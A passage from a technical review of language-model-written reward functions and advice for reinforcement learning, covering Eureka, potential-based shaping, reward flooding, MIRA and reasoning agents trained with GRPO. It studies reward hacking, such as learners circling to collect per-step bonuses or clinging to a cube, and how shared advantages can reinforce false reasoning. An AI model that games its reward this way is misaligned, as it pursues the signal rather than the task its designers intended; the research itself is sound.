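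*Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) added a test of whether the generated code measures what it should. GPT-4 looked at pictures of the start and end of a task and wrote a program to check whether the agent had completed each subtask. Each check had to register success in 2 expert attempts and only rarely in 100 random ones. For DoorKey, the programs checked whether the key had disappeared from the picture and whether the door had changed shape. GPT-4 failed twice on the key check and four times on the door check before producing versions that passed. With the resulting bonuses, an agent solved DoorKey-8×8 within a million steps, while PPO without them did not. The test needs expert attempts, which are hard to get for a task nobody has solved.

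A person can also watch the trained learner and give the language model feedback for revising the reward function. In Xie and colleagues' cube-stacking task, the robot put one cube on another but would not let go. Under the generated function, holding the cube in place earned about 3 per step, releasing it correctly earned 5, and dropping it elsewhere earned at most 1, so letting go was risky. After a person wrote that the robot should release the cube, GPT-4 added a reward for doing so. Two rounds of such feedback raised success from zero to nearly 100% when the first function was reasonably good, but helped less when it was poor. In 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, learners trained on GPT-4's functions did about as well as, or better than, those trained on functions written by experts.

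### Searching for a better function

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the human reviewer with a search. GPT-4 received the parts of the simulator's source code that define its variables and wrote 16 reward functions. A program trained an agent with each function and scored the agent by the task's own measure of success. GPT-4 then received the best function and a record of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. Ma and colleagues ran this five-round search five times for each task, producing 400 functions per task.

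The record can show the model, for example, that a penalty stayed constant throughout training and needs rescaling. When Ma and colleagues withheld the record and gave the model only the success scores, the average result on nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%. Revision also worked better than writing more first drafts, since two rounds of 16 functions gave better results than one round of 32.

Eureka's reward functions matched or beat expert-written ones on 24 of 29 robot tasks. The comparison favoured the experts in one way, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their rewards, and Eureka in another, because its search chose functions using the same measure used in the final comparison.

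The search also gives some protection against bad incentives, because a learner that collects reward without doing the task scores badly, and the program discards its function. This protection depends on how well the score measures success. Ma and colleagues showed 20 people videos of two simulated humanoids, one trained on Eureka's best function and one on a function revised after a person's written comments. Most viewers preferred the second, which ran a little slower but more steadily. The method also needs hundreds of training runs, which was practical only because the simulators ran on graphics processors.

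### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Some added rewards are mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and this guarantee does not depend on any search. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this for the form STO-RL uses, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the learner moves from state s to state s′ and Φ is the potential, which can take any value in each state. They also proved that no other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, preserves the best policy in every environment.

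The reason is that the added rewards cancel. Over an episode of T steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the learner cannot influence its starting state. The same cancellation applies from any later state, so shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and does not change which action is best.

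Suppose that in DoorKey the potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 once the learner holds the key, 0.6 once the door is open, and 0 at the end. With γ = 0.99, the twelve-action solution earns these extra rewards:

| Step | Event | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | picks up the key | +0.297 |
| 3–6 | carries the key to the door | −0.003 per step |
| 7 | opens the door | +0.294 |
| 8–11 | walks towards the goal | −0.006 per step |
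| 12 | reaches the goal | −0.600 |

After discounting, these add up to exactly 0. The learner still benefits, as it does from a subgoal bonus, because it gets the reward for the key immediately. It can't exploit the reward by picking up the key and dropping it again, because dropping it subtracts 0.3, which cancels the gain.

The guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy does not cover how fast the learner finds it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the learner's initial action values. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, and the learner has to unlearn a bad one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally, but tolerated changes in the size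 of the rewards much better than ordinary shaping.

### Reward flooding

One reward function that Wang and colleagues collected gave 0.02 for every forward step in DoorKey-8×8. Fifty such steps give the learner as much as a success reward of 1, and further steps give it more. Even with discounting at γ = 0.99, 250 forward steps give a total of about 1.84, whereas the twelve-action solution to the small room would give about 0.97, including its own forward steps. In practice, the learner walked in circles and succeeded in about 5% of episodes.

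No potential could produce this reward. When a learner walks in a circle back to its starting state, potential-based rewards cancel out, but the forward bonus keeps accumulating. Wang and colleagues call this fault *reward flooding*. The one-time subgoal bonuses of the earlier methods cannot cause it, but they carry no guarantee either.

The second common fault was incorrect use of the environment's interface. In MiniGrid, action 0 means turn left and action 2 means move forward, but some functions treated the action numbers as directions of travel. Others read variables that the environment did not provide. Wang and colleagues occasionally found a third fault, bonuses too small to have an effect, but it was hard to distinguish from a learner's failure to learn.

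### One attempt against several

Wang and colleagues tested reward code in 13 environments: nine MiniGrid tasks and four robot tasks in a physics simulator. Haiku 4.5 wrote the functions, PPO trained the learners, and most conditions had ten training runs, each with a newly written function. In the *one-shot* condition, Haiku wrote one function. In the *refined* condition, a program first trained a learner for 500 episodes. If fewer than 95% of episodes succeeded, it sent Haiku the code, the scores and a diagnosis, for up to three rounds, and then trained a new learner from scratch.

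The program used simple rules for the diagnosis. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, it warned that the learner might be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If both figures were below 0.1, it warned that the shaping might be too weak.

The table gives average success rates over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes:

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Written by a person |
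|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the other two MiniGrid tasks, every method succeeded less than 1% of the time. Shaping helped most in DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where plain PPO rarely succeeds and the steps are easy to name. In LavaGap, where the learner must walk around lava to reach a goal, one-shot code hurt performance substantially, and even refined code did worse than no shaping. In the smallest DoorKey room, which PPO solves without shaping, one-shot code lowered the success rate to 85.3%.

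One-shot results also varied widely between runs. In DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation was 47 percentage points, which means most functions worked almost perfectly or hardly at all. To find out whether the code or the training caused this, Wang and colleagues trained learners on every combination of five functions and five random seeds. The choice of function accounted for about 96% of the variation (confidence interval 66% to 100%).

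In one DoorKey-8×8 run, refinement started with the function that gave a reward of 0.01 per step for holding the key, and 29% of trial episodes succeeded. Haiku removed that bonus and rewarded the learner for getting further across the room, which raised success to 67%. Larger one-time bonuses raised it to 78%. The final version dropped the continuing exploration bonuses and penalised the learner for standing still too long, and 99% of episodes succeeded after full training.

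### What the controls take away

The refined condition differs from the one-shot condition in more than its diagnosis. It used up to 1,500 extra episodes, gave the model more attempts, and added a fixed list of common mistakes to the prompt. Extra training explains little, because PPO without shaping reached only 4.7% in DoorKey-8×8 when it received the same total of 4,500 episodes. The list of mistakes explains much more. Wang and colleagues varied what Haiku received when it revised a function:

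| Information given for the revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Scores and fixed warnings | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores, fixed warnings and a diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed warnings, such as not to add bonuses at every step, closed about two-thirds of the gap in DoorKey-8×8 and four-fifths in KeyCorridor. The remaining gains from the diagnosis could be due to chance. The diagnosis could also be misleading. When Wang and colleagues switched off the warning about collecting bonuses, KeyCorridor success rose from 71% to 100%, although with only three runs each.

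A stricter test gave the one-shot model the same warnings, along with a full description of the interface. The refined functions started from exactly the same first drafts. Wang and colleagues ran this test with Haiku and two stronger models:

| Model | Task | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
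| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, which requires stronger evidence because one of six comparisons can easily look impressive by chance. The interface errors also disappeared from the final code. A better prompt therefore achieved much of what in the headline result had seemed to come from debugging.

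But the test was too small to show that refinement is useless. With Opus 5 in KeyCorridor, four of the ten runs improved and six were tied. If refinement made no difference, four untied runs would all change in the same direction 12.5% of the time. The correction multiplies that by six, to 75%, so even a large improvement in those four runs could not have been statistically significant. For Haiku in the same task, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 40 points to a gain of 30.

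Generating alternative reward functions may work as well as diagnosing faults. In another control, Haiku wrote two functions, revised the better one twice using only its scores, and kept the best, within the same limits of four calls and 4,500 episodes. This method reached 98.4% in DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% in KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with a diagnosis, though neither difference was statistically clear.

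The 86.7% on KeyCorridor in the main experiment is the least reliable figure. Repeating the same refinement procedure gave 71% with three runs and 55% with five. The DoorKey-8×8 result was more stable, at 93% and 97% in the same repeats.

The diagnosis failed in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward continuously for moving forward. Hopper has no success criterion, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside a high reward and warned of cheating every time. Haiku responded by removing useful terms from the reward function. Agents trained on the refined rewards reached an average return of 525, while PPO with the ordinary reward reached 882 in the same number of episodes.

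### Building the reward from a list of subtasks

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, used the potential-based form to prevent flooding. They asked GPT-4o to write the code in three steps, reasoning in comments as it went. It first listed subtasks, such as "move to object" and "grasp object". It then wrote a condition for recognising the current subtask, and finally a measure of progress within each subtask, from 0 to 1. The training program uses the number of completed subtasks plus progress on the current one as the potential Φ, and adds a bonus for success. The learner also receives the name of the current subtask, converted into numbers.

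On simulated robot-arm tasks, this method learned faster than Text2Reward and a version of ELLM in nearly every case. On two of the harder tasks, lifting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it reached nearly 100% success while the other methods stayed below 15%.

The most informative experiment rewarded the learner at each step with the progress score itself instead of the change in it. Success rose and then fell, while the total reward kept rising. A learner rewarded for its current level of progress can probably collect more reward by staying at an advanced stage than by finishing, much like the DoorKey learner that is rewarded for holding the key. The subtasks and progress function were the same, so the difference came from the form of the reward.

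Even with this form, the potential can contain errors. In Zhang and colleagues' example function, the robot must carry an object to a goal. The code should divide the remaining distance by the initial distance to the goal, but it divides by the distance the object has moved. For an object that has moved 2 cm and has 20 cm to go, the progress score is 2 + (1 − 10) = −7, so the learner would lose about 8 points for lifting the object. On arrival, the score falls to 1 when it should rise to 4. Ng and colleagues' theorem still holds, so the best policy is the same, but a learner trained on this code would receive misleading signals at two of the most important moments. An execution test would miss both mistakes, because the code runs without crashing as long as its variables exist, but checking that the score rises during an expert's attempt would reveal them.

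### Rewards from a model's judgement

When situations are easier to judge than to program, a reward function can be trained on a language model's judgements. *Motif* (2023) did this for NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game, by showing a language model pairs of game messages and asking which was better. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, preferred a message about a staircase to "It's solid stone", because stairs suggest progress. This approach needs no code for recognising subtasks, but the reward depends on what the model knows about the game. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older Google model, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. The trained function is also harder to inspect than code, so the researchers ranked game messages by the reward each earned to see what behaviour it would encourage.

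## Advice about actions, and how learning recovers from bad advice

An adviser can also tell the learner which action to take next. In DoorKey, the advice would be "move forward" rather than a subgoal such as fetching the key. The training program can show this advice to the learner, follow it on some exploratory steps, train the learner to imitate it, or use it to adjust the advantages that PPO learns from. Some of the advice will be wrong, and how much harm it does depends on where the advice enters the learning rule and whether the advice ever stops.

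### Hints the learner can ignore

Jain and Grossmann leave the learning algorithm unchanged and add the adviser's hint to the observation:

o′ = (o, h, h_avail)

Here o is what the learner normally sees, h is the number of the recommended action, and h_avail is 1 on steps with a hint and 0 otherwise. A DoorKey learner would receive these two numbers in addition to the 147 that describe its view. If actions that match the hints tend to lead to success, PPO computes positive advantages for them and the learner starts to follow the hints. If not, it learns to ignore them.

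The learner can discount bad hints only if it can tell them apart from good ones. For example, if hints are wrong mainly when the target is out of view, the learner can rely on them only when the target is in view. If wrong hints look just like right ones, it has to give them all the same weight.

Jain and Grossmann trained learners on three single-room BabyAI tasks: walking to an object (GoToObj), opening a door (OpenDoor) and picking up an object described by its position (PickupLoc). The table gives final success rates:

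| Task | PPO alone | Hints every 10 steps | Hints every 5 steps | Oracle hints every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OpenDoor | 74.2% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| PickupLoc | 17.2% | 18.9% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

They conclude that hints help more on harder tasks, but the oracle results suggest another explanation, which is that the language model probably gave worse hints about doors than about objects. In OpenDoor, the oracle's perfect hints raised success by 22 points, while the language model's hints raised it by less than one. In PickupLoc, the language model's hints achieved about half of the oracle's 25-point gain. The audit of 30 hints can't confirm this explanation because it pooled all three tasks.

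The learner may also have found out what its task was from the hints. The adviser received the mission text, but the learner in the main comparison did not, so in PickupLoc it could find out which object to pick up only from the hints. Giving the learner the mission text did not help, however. With the text, its success rate was 15.9% without hints and 20.4% with hints, and the latter is nine points lower than with hints alone. Either the larger input slowed learning or results vary that much between runs, and the published table does not report the variation.

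Training was also short. The longest run was five million steps, which would be about 830,000 episodes even if each lasted only six steps. In the original BabyAI tests, PPO needed at least 1.4 million episodes to master PickupLoc. The experiment therefore compares early learning, and the learner without hints might have caught up later.

### What a query buys

The clearest gain was in speed. In GoToObj, the learner reached 50% success after 120,000 steps with hints, compared with 1.08 million without them. The gain in OpenDoor was much smaller, with 400,000 steps compared with 475,000.

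With one hint every five steps, the faster GoToObj run needed about 24,000 queries. At the speeds that Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues measured for a language model and for MiniGrid, sending those queries one at a time would take 13 to 33 hours, while simulating the 960,000 steps that the hints saved would take 5 to 16 minutes. A run of five million steps would need a million queries. Jain and Grossmann call this overhead their main limitation. Frequent hints make more sense when each step is slow or expensive, as on a physical robot.

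Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, built a controller that decides when a learner should ask an adviser. Before each possible query, the controller predicts the adviser's possible replies and estimates how each would change the learner's return. It sends the query only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds the query's price. The learner follows the advice only if its own value estimates support the recommended action.

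They tested this on two BabyAI tasks, with 20 runs of 60 episodes each. The adviser in the table is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model:

| When the learner asks | GoToObj return | GoToObj queries | GoToLocal return | GoToLocal queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| At every step | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the expected gain exceeds the cost | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

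Asking for advice at every step was worse than never asking, because bad advice kept overriding an improving policy. A stronger adviser would presumably do less harm. Selective asking helped in GoToObj but brought no measurable benefit in GoToLocal, where the controller still made 59 queries.

The controller's choice of when to ask for advice made little difference. When Shihab and colleagues used the same number of queries on the earliest steps instead, the results were statistically indistinguishable. In a longer GoToObj run, the advantage over never asking had shrunk to within the margin of error by episode 500. A few queries at the start gave most of the benefit, at least with these advisers.

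### Imitating the adviser, and when to stop

*Distillation* trains one model to imitate another. In LLM4Teach, a method that Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced, the learner minimises two losses at once:

L = L_RL + λ × D(π_adviser, π_learner)

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, D measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from the adviser's, and λ is the weight on imitation. The adviser chooses among existing skills, such as "fetch the key", and the chosen skill determines the action.

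The program asks the adviser the same question several times and turns the answers into probabilities. If, at the start of the small DoorKey room, four of five answers choose fetching the key, which means moving forward, and one chooses opening the door, which means turning left, the learner imitates a policy that moves forward 80% of the time and turns left 20% of the time. If the learner starts with equal probabilities for all seven actions, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from this policy is 0.8 × ln(0.8 × 7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 × 7) ≈ 1.45. The loss pushes this divergence towards 0. Inconsistent advice therefore gives the learner a less definite target, but an adviser that makes the same mistake every time still gives it a definite one.

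*Annealing* means reducing the weight of guidance during training until the learner relies on its own experience. Zhou and colleagues lower this weight, λ, steadily, hold it at a small constant value for a while, and then set it to 0. After that, the learner no longer needs the language model, and rewards can correct the mistakes it copied. They report that the learner eventually outperformed the language model on the tasks they tested.

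Keeping the weight fixed can limit the final result. *RetireOPD* (2026), a study of agents that learn from a teacher model, compared three fixed weights. The largest, 0.1, gave the fastest early progress but a lower final success rate. The smallest, 0.001, gave slow early progress, and 0.01 gave the best final result. The argument for annealing the weight is that the best value changed during training.

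Annealing can also remove good advice. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes an agent for autonomous cyber operations that imitated a language model with eight billion parameters. One version lost its guidance gradually while continuing to learn from the environment. It started well but fell back to the level of ordinary PPO. Another version, whose guidance ended by episode 240, stopped learning after copying the model and outperformed both the first version and ordinary PPO. An agent can keep what it copied only if its rewards reinforce that behaviour or if it stops learning.

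### Demonstrations from a written program

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a program that gives the advice, then ran the program to produce demonstrations. They prompted the model with a description of the task and the manual for RLang, a language for giving task knowledge to reinforcement-learning agents. They did not query the model during training.

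For Unlock, a MiniGrid task in which the learner has to find a key and open a locked door, the program goes through a list of rules in order. If a closed door is directly ahead, it toggles the door. If the key is directly ahead, it picks up the key. If it can see the key, it turns or walks towards it. If it can see the door, it turns or walks towards that. If no rule applies, it follows the wall.

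Programs like this often went wrong. Some walked in a closed loop through the room, and others alternated between the same few actions, probably because the rules depend only on the current view. In the condensed Unlock program that Kadkol and Wong publish, the door rule does not check whether the learner has the key. A learner that faced the locked door without the key would toggle, see the same view and toggle again until time ran out.

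The researchers watched each program run and described its faults to the model, which then revised it. Empty, where the learner only has to walk to a goal, needed no corrections. BlockedUnlockPickup, where it has to move an obstacle, unlock a door and fetch a box, needed about six. Kadkol and Wong describe the human effort as effectively zero, but someone had to recognise and explain each failure.

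### Following the program during exploration

The program also helped the learner explore. Kadkol and Wong used DQN, and at each step of training, the learner did one of three things:

- with probability ε/2, it took a random action
- with probability ε/2, it took the action the program advised
- otherwise, it took the action with the highest estimated value

They lowered ε from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first fifth of training, which cut the share of advised actions from 25% to 2.5%. At the start, a correct program gives each right action a probability of at least 0.25 + 0.25 ÷ 7, or 2/7, even if the network's own choice is always wrong. That is twice the 1/7 chance of a random learner. The DoorKey solution takes twelve actions, so the chance of completing that sequence is 2¹² times higher, rising from 1 in 13.8 billion to about 1 in 3.4 million.

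DQN tolerates bad advice of this kind fairly well. It learns from stored steps regardless of how the program chose the actions, and it updates each estimate towards

y = r + γ max Q(o′, a′)

The learning target depends on the reward and the next observation, not on whether the adviser recommended the action. A bad recommendation wastes a step, but the agent still records the true result.

### Why copied actions collapsed

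Before live training, Kadkol and Wong also trained the Q-network, which estimates action values, on the program's successful demonstrations. On Unlock, UnlockPickup and BlockedUnlockPickup, learners with both this pretraining and the exploration advice improved early, while plain DQN stayed near zero for most of training.

To find out how much bad advice matters, the researchers damaged a program that solved UnlockPickup perfectly. In this task, the learner has to find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box in the next room. The program had eight sub-skills and could read the full state of the environment. The researchers replaced one or two of its sub-skills with random actions, choosing from finding the key, picking it up, walking to the door, opening it and finding the box.

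Learners trained on the damaged demonstrations began with high returns in most cases, because they reproduced the program's behaviour. Their returns then fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and one million steps. With one damaged sub-skill, they recovered to only about 0.4 to 0.7 by two million steps.

Kadkol and Wong explain that the network had learned values only for the actions the program took. The network therefore preferred the program's mistakes too, and live training overwrote the copied behaviour before the learner found a replacement. Copied mistakes are probably not the whole cause, since learners collapsed even when the damaged program still earned about 0.88. Another likely cause is the max in the DQN target, which includes actions that never appeared in the demonstrations, so one overestimated action can spread errors to earlier steps.

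### Learning which situations are promising

Their alternative learns the value of situations and leaves the choice of action open. It works in four steps:

1. Run the damaged program for 200 episodes and keep the failures as well as the successes.
2. Train a network to imitate the program using only what the learner can see.
3. Run the imitator for another 200 episodes and train a value network V(o) on the returns that actually followed each observation.
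4. Start the learner with Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action.

The learner starts with no preference among actions, so it has no wrong preference to unlearn, but its value estimates, V, are higher in situations that tend to lead to success. Suppose V is 0.4 at the start of DoorKey and 0.7 once the learner holds the key. In front of the key, all seven actions start at about 0.4. If the learner picks up the key, the target for that action is 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69. If it bumps into a wall, the target is about 0.40. Picking up the key once is therefore enough to steer the learner towards that action, even if the program never did it reliably.

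Wiewiora's proof implies that starting with Q(o, a) = V(o) works much like the potential-based shaping described earlier, with V as the potential. The proof covers a learner that stores a separate value for every state and action, so it applies only approximately to a neural network.

Learners that started this way did not collapse, and plain DQN stayed near zero throughout. The results depended strongly on which sub-skill was damaged:

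| Sub-skill replaced with random actions | Return of the damaged program | Learner's return |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key, or opening the door | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Walking to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | about 0.2 | similar only near the end of training |
| Walking to the door and finding the box | not stated | about 0.6, with wide variation |

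When the learner stands in front of the key, a random action has a one-in-seven chance of picking it up, and if the learner turns away, the intact rules lead it back to the key. But crossing a room to find a box takes many correct moves in a row, which random actions rarely produce.

The comparison does not show which change prevented the collapse, because the two methods also differ in whether they keep failed episodes and in how they calculate training targets. Random damage is also milder than a wrong rule, because random actions sometimes succeed and a wrong rule repeats the same error.

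In an earlier test with hand-written programs, the worst program did not check whether the learner held the key, so it could try the door before getting it. In the Empty and Unlock tasks, learners trained on its demonstrations caught up with the others within a million steps. In the longer UnlockPickup task, they levelled off at a return of about 0.1, while learners with better programs started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

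### Adding advice to the advantage

*MIRA* stores advice in a memory and uses it to adjust PPO's learning signal. The memory holds short sequences of observations and actions, each with the subgoal it serves, an estimated reward and a confidence score. Some sequences come from the language model and others from the learner's own successes. When the learner finds a better sequence for a subgoal, the new sequence replaces the old one. MIRA also deletes sequences that go unused for long enough.

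For each step the learner takes, the program calculates a *utility* U, which measures how closely the step matches a stored sequence:

U = confidence × estimated reward × match of subgoals × match of position, direction and action

Suppose a stored step towards the key has a confidence of 0.8 and an estimated reward of 0.5. If the learner makes the same move from the same square, facing the same direction and pursuing the same subgoal, U is 0.4. If it faces a different direction, the last factor falls to 0.7 and U to 0.28.

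PPO then learns from a shaped advantage in place of the ordinary advantage A:

Ã = ηA + ξU

Early in training, when every reward is 0 and the advantage A is close to 0, a step with utility U = 0.4 and weight ξ = 0.25 gets a shaped advantage of 0.1, so PPO makes that step more likely before the learner has ever succeeded. During training, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0. The utility does not change the reward or the returns that train the value network, so it cannot build up in the value estimates the way a bonus for every forward step can.

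The weight ξ has to fall. Once a policy is nearly optimal, the best action has an advantage of about 0 and every other action has a negative one. If a slower action has an advantage of −0.05 but matches the memory, a constant ξU of 0.1 would raise that to +0.05, and PPO would make the worse action more likely. A shorter paper, *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026), uses the simpler form Ã = A + ξU and argues that the utility naturally becomes negligible as A becomes more reliable. But a reliable advantage can still be small, so ξ still has to fall.

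### Results against constant supervision

*MIRA* compares its method with LLM4Teach, which queries the adviser about every step in a training batch. The table gives success rates on room layouts that the learners had not seen in training:

| Task | PPO alone | LLM4Teach, constant supervision | Stored advice, few queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 2.3% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| LavaCrossing | 1.7% | 93.1% | 91.3% |
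| RedBlueDoor | 3.6% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| RedBall | 53.9% | 95.8% | 95.6% |

None of the differences between the two guided methods was statistically significant, but with so few runs, that does not prove the methods are equal. For the average return in DoorKey, where the maximum is 1, the 95% confidence interval is consistent with either method being ahead by about 0.2.

The difference in queries was much larger. In Distracted DoorKey, which adds irrelevant objects, the method with stored advice used about 30 queries per run, seven before training and about 20 during it. LLM4Teach used more than 500 before its policy stabilised. LLM4Teach learned faster at first, but both methods reached similar final returns.

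Queries during training also raised returns more than the first batch of advice did. In DoorKey, PPO alone ended with an average return of 0.009. Advice collected before training raised this to 0.295, allowing ten queries during training raised it to 0.902, and allowing twenty raised it to 0.910. These results, like those of Shihab and colleagues, suggest that a small number of queries can provide most of the benefit, though here the program sent them when the learner was stuck.

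### When mistakes wash out

A mistake in the starting values can fade during training, but a mistake in the reward keeps misleading the learner. *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics* (Wu, 2024) tested this difference directly. For each task, GPT-4 supplied two to four examples, each with a state, an action and an estimated value, and the training program fitted the learner's action values to them. The learner then continued training with TD3, a relative of DQN for continuous actions such as motor forces.

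On all eight control tasks, the learner with these examples needed fewer steps than plain TD3 to reach 80% of peak performance. Most gains were modest. The largest gain on a task that both methods solved was in Hopper, a one-legged robot, where steps fell from 474,000 to 269,000.

Wu then supplied deliberately wrong values for Pendulum, a task in which the learner has to swing a pendulum upright. The values encouraged the learner to let the pendulum hang still. The learner recovered whether the wrong advice came at the start, in the middle, after it had mastered the task, or every 10,000 steps. A learner that received the same advice as an added reward did not recover. This reward was not potential-based, so it changed which policy was best, and more training could not correct the error.

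A learner can recover from bad advice because updating every action in every state once multiplies the largest error in its values by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 0.5 falls below 0.01 after about 390 rounds of updates. This argument requires the advice to stop and the learner to keep trying every action. Wu's proof shows only that the values converge to the best ones for the experience collected, and that experience may never include the right action if advice leads the learner to assign it no value.

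The amount of exploration that remains determines which mistakes a learner corrects. Suppose advice has taught a DoorKey learner that toggling is useless, and 2.5% of its actions are random, as at the end of Kadkol and Wong's schedule. Standing at the door with the key, it would toggle by chance about once in 280 steps, so it would soon discover the mistake. If the discovery required two such unlikely actions in a row, they would occur by chance only about once in 78,000 steps. This helps explain why Kadkol and Wong's learners recovered quickly from a bad rule for opening the door but slowly from a bad rule for finding the box.

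The convergence argument in *MIRA* has similar limits. It assumes that advantages and utilities stay within fixed bounds, that η approaches 1 and ξ approaches 0, and that each update changes the policy only slightly. Under these assumptions, the shaped update becomes the ordinary PPO update, and the shaped method eventually leaves unchanged any policy that PPO would leave unchanged. PPO discourages large policy changes but does not strictly prevent them, so the assumption of small updates may not hold.

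A learner that always fails is one such policy, because its advantages are all 0. The proof therefore rules out a permanent bias from the advice but does not guarantee that the learner will solve the task. A second theorem shows that the utility keeps early updates from vanishing, but not that those updates point in the right direction.

In the experiments, when Gemma 3, an open Google model, supplied the advice from the start, its plans had the learner check the door after every pickup, and the learner performed poorly. With advice from Claude Sonnet 4, the learner made early progress, then plateaued, and eventually recovered as its own experience updated the memory.

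## Agents that reason before each action

In the arrangements described so far, a separate adviser did the reasoning and passed the result to the learner. The learner can also be a language model, or a vision-language-action model, that writes its own reasoning and then acts. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write such a policy as a product of two probabilities:

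π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The model sees an observation o, writes reasoning z, then chooses an action a with both o and z in its input.

### How one reward updates both parts

Reinforcement learning treats the reasoning and the action as a single output. Methods such as PPO raise or lower the logarithm of the policy's probability in proportion to the advantage, and here that logarithm is a sum:

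log π(a, z | o) = log π(z | o) + log π(a | z, o)

Both terms receive the same advantage, so a success makes the action and the reasoning before it more likely, even if that reasoning was false.

Suppose an agent learning DoorKey doesn't have the key. Half the time it writes "I need the key", and half the time it writes "the door is open". It moves towards the key 90% of the time after the true statement and 60% of the time after the false one. It therefore makes the right move 75% of the time overall, and 40% of those right moves (0.30 ÷ 0.75) follow the false statement. If each right move earns a reward, the rewards for that 40% reinforce the false statement.

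The true statement still earns more on average, 0.9 against 0.6, but this difference shrinks as the learner gets better at acting. If the learner moves towards the key 95% of the time after either statement, the reward no longer favours the true one.

Longer tasks make it even harder to tell which actions earned the reward. Many recent agents learn with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which runs the same task several times and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, equal to that attempt's reward minus the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. Two attempts both earn 0.4. In one, the agent never gathers the items it needs, while in the other it gathers them all and then misreads the result. GRPO gives both attempts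 the same advantage, so it treats the correct gathering in the second like the failure to gather in the first. In the paper's experiments, a ScienceWorld attempt runs to about 4,000 tokens.

### From prompted to trained reasoning

ReAct (Yao and colleagues, 2022) was the first well-known agent of this kind. It gave a language model one or two worked examples in which written thoughts alternate with actions and observations. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, ReAct with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM completed 71% of tasks with its best prompt, compared with 45% when the examples contained actions but no thoughts. Because ReAct uses prompting alone, with no training, it depends on what the model can already do. In *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ReAct with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored only 3.7 out of 100 on ALFWorld's unseen tasks.

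Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained an agent to imitate thoughts as well as actions. They used a million demonstrations from the hardest BabyAI level and produced the thoughts by translating the expert program's internal state into sentences. One part of the network writes a thought, and another chooses an action with that thought as input. The training loss adds the errors of both parts:

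L = −log π(a | z, o) − α log π(z | o)

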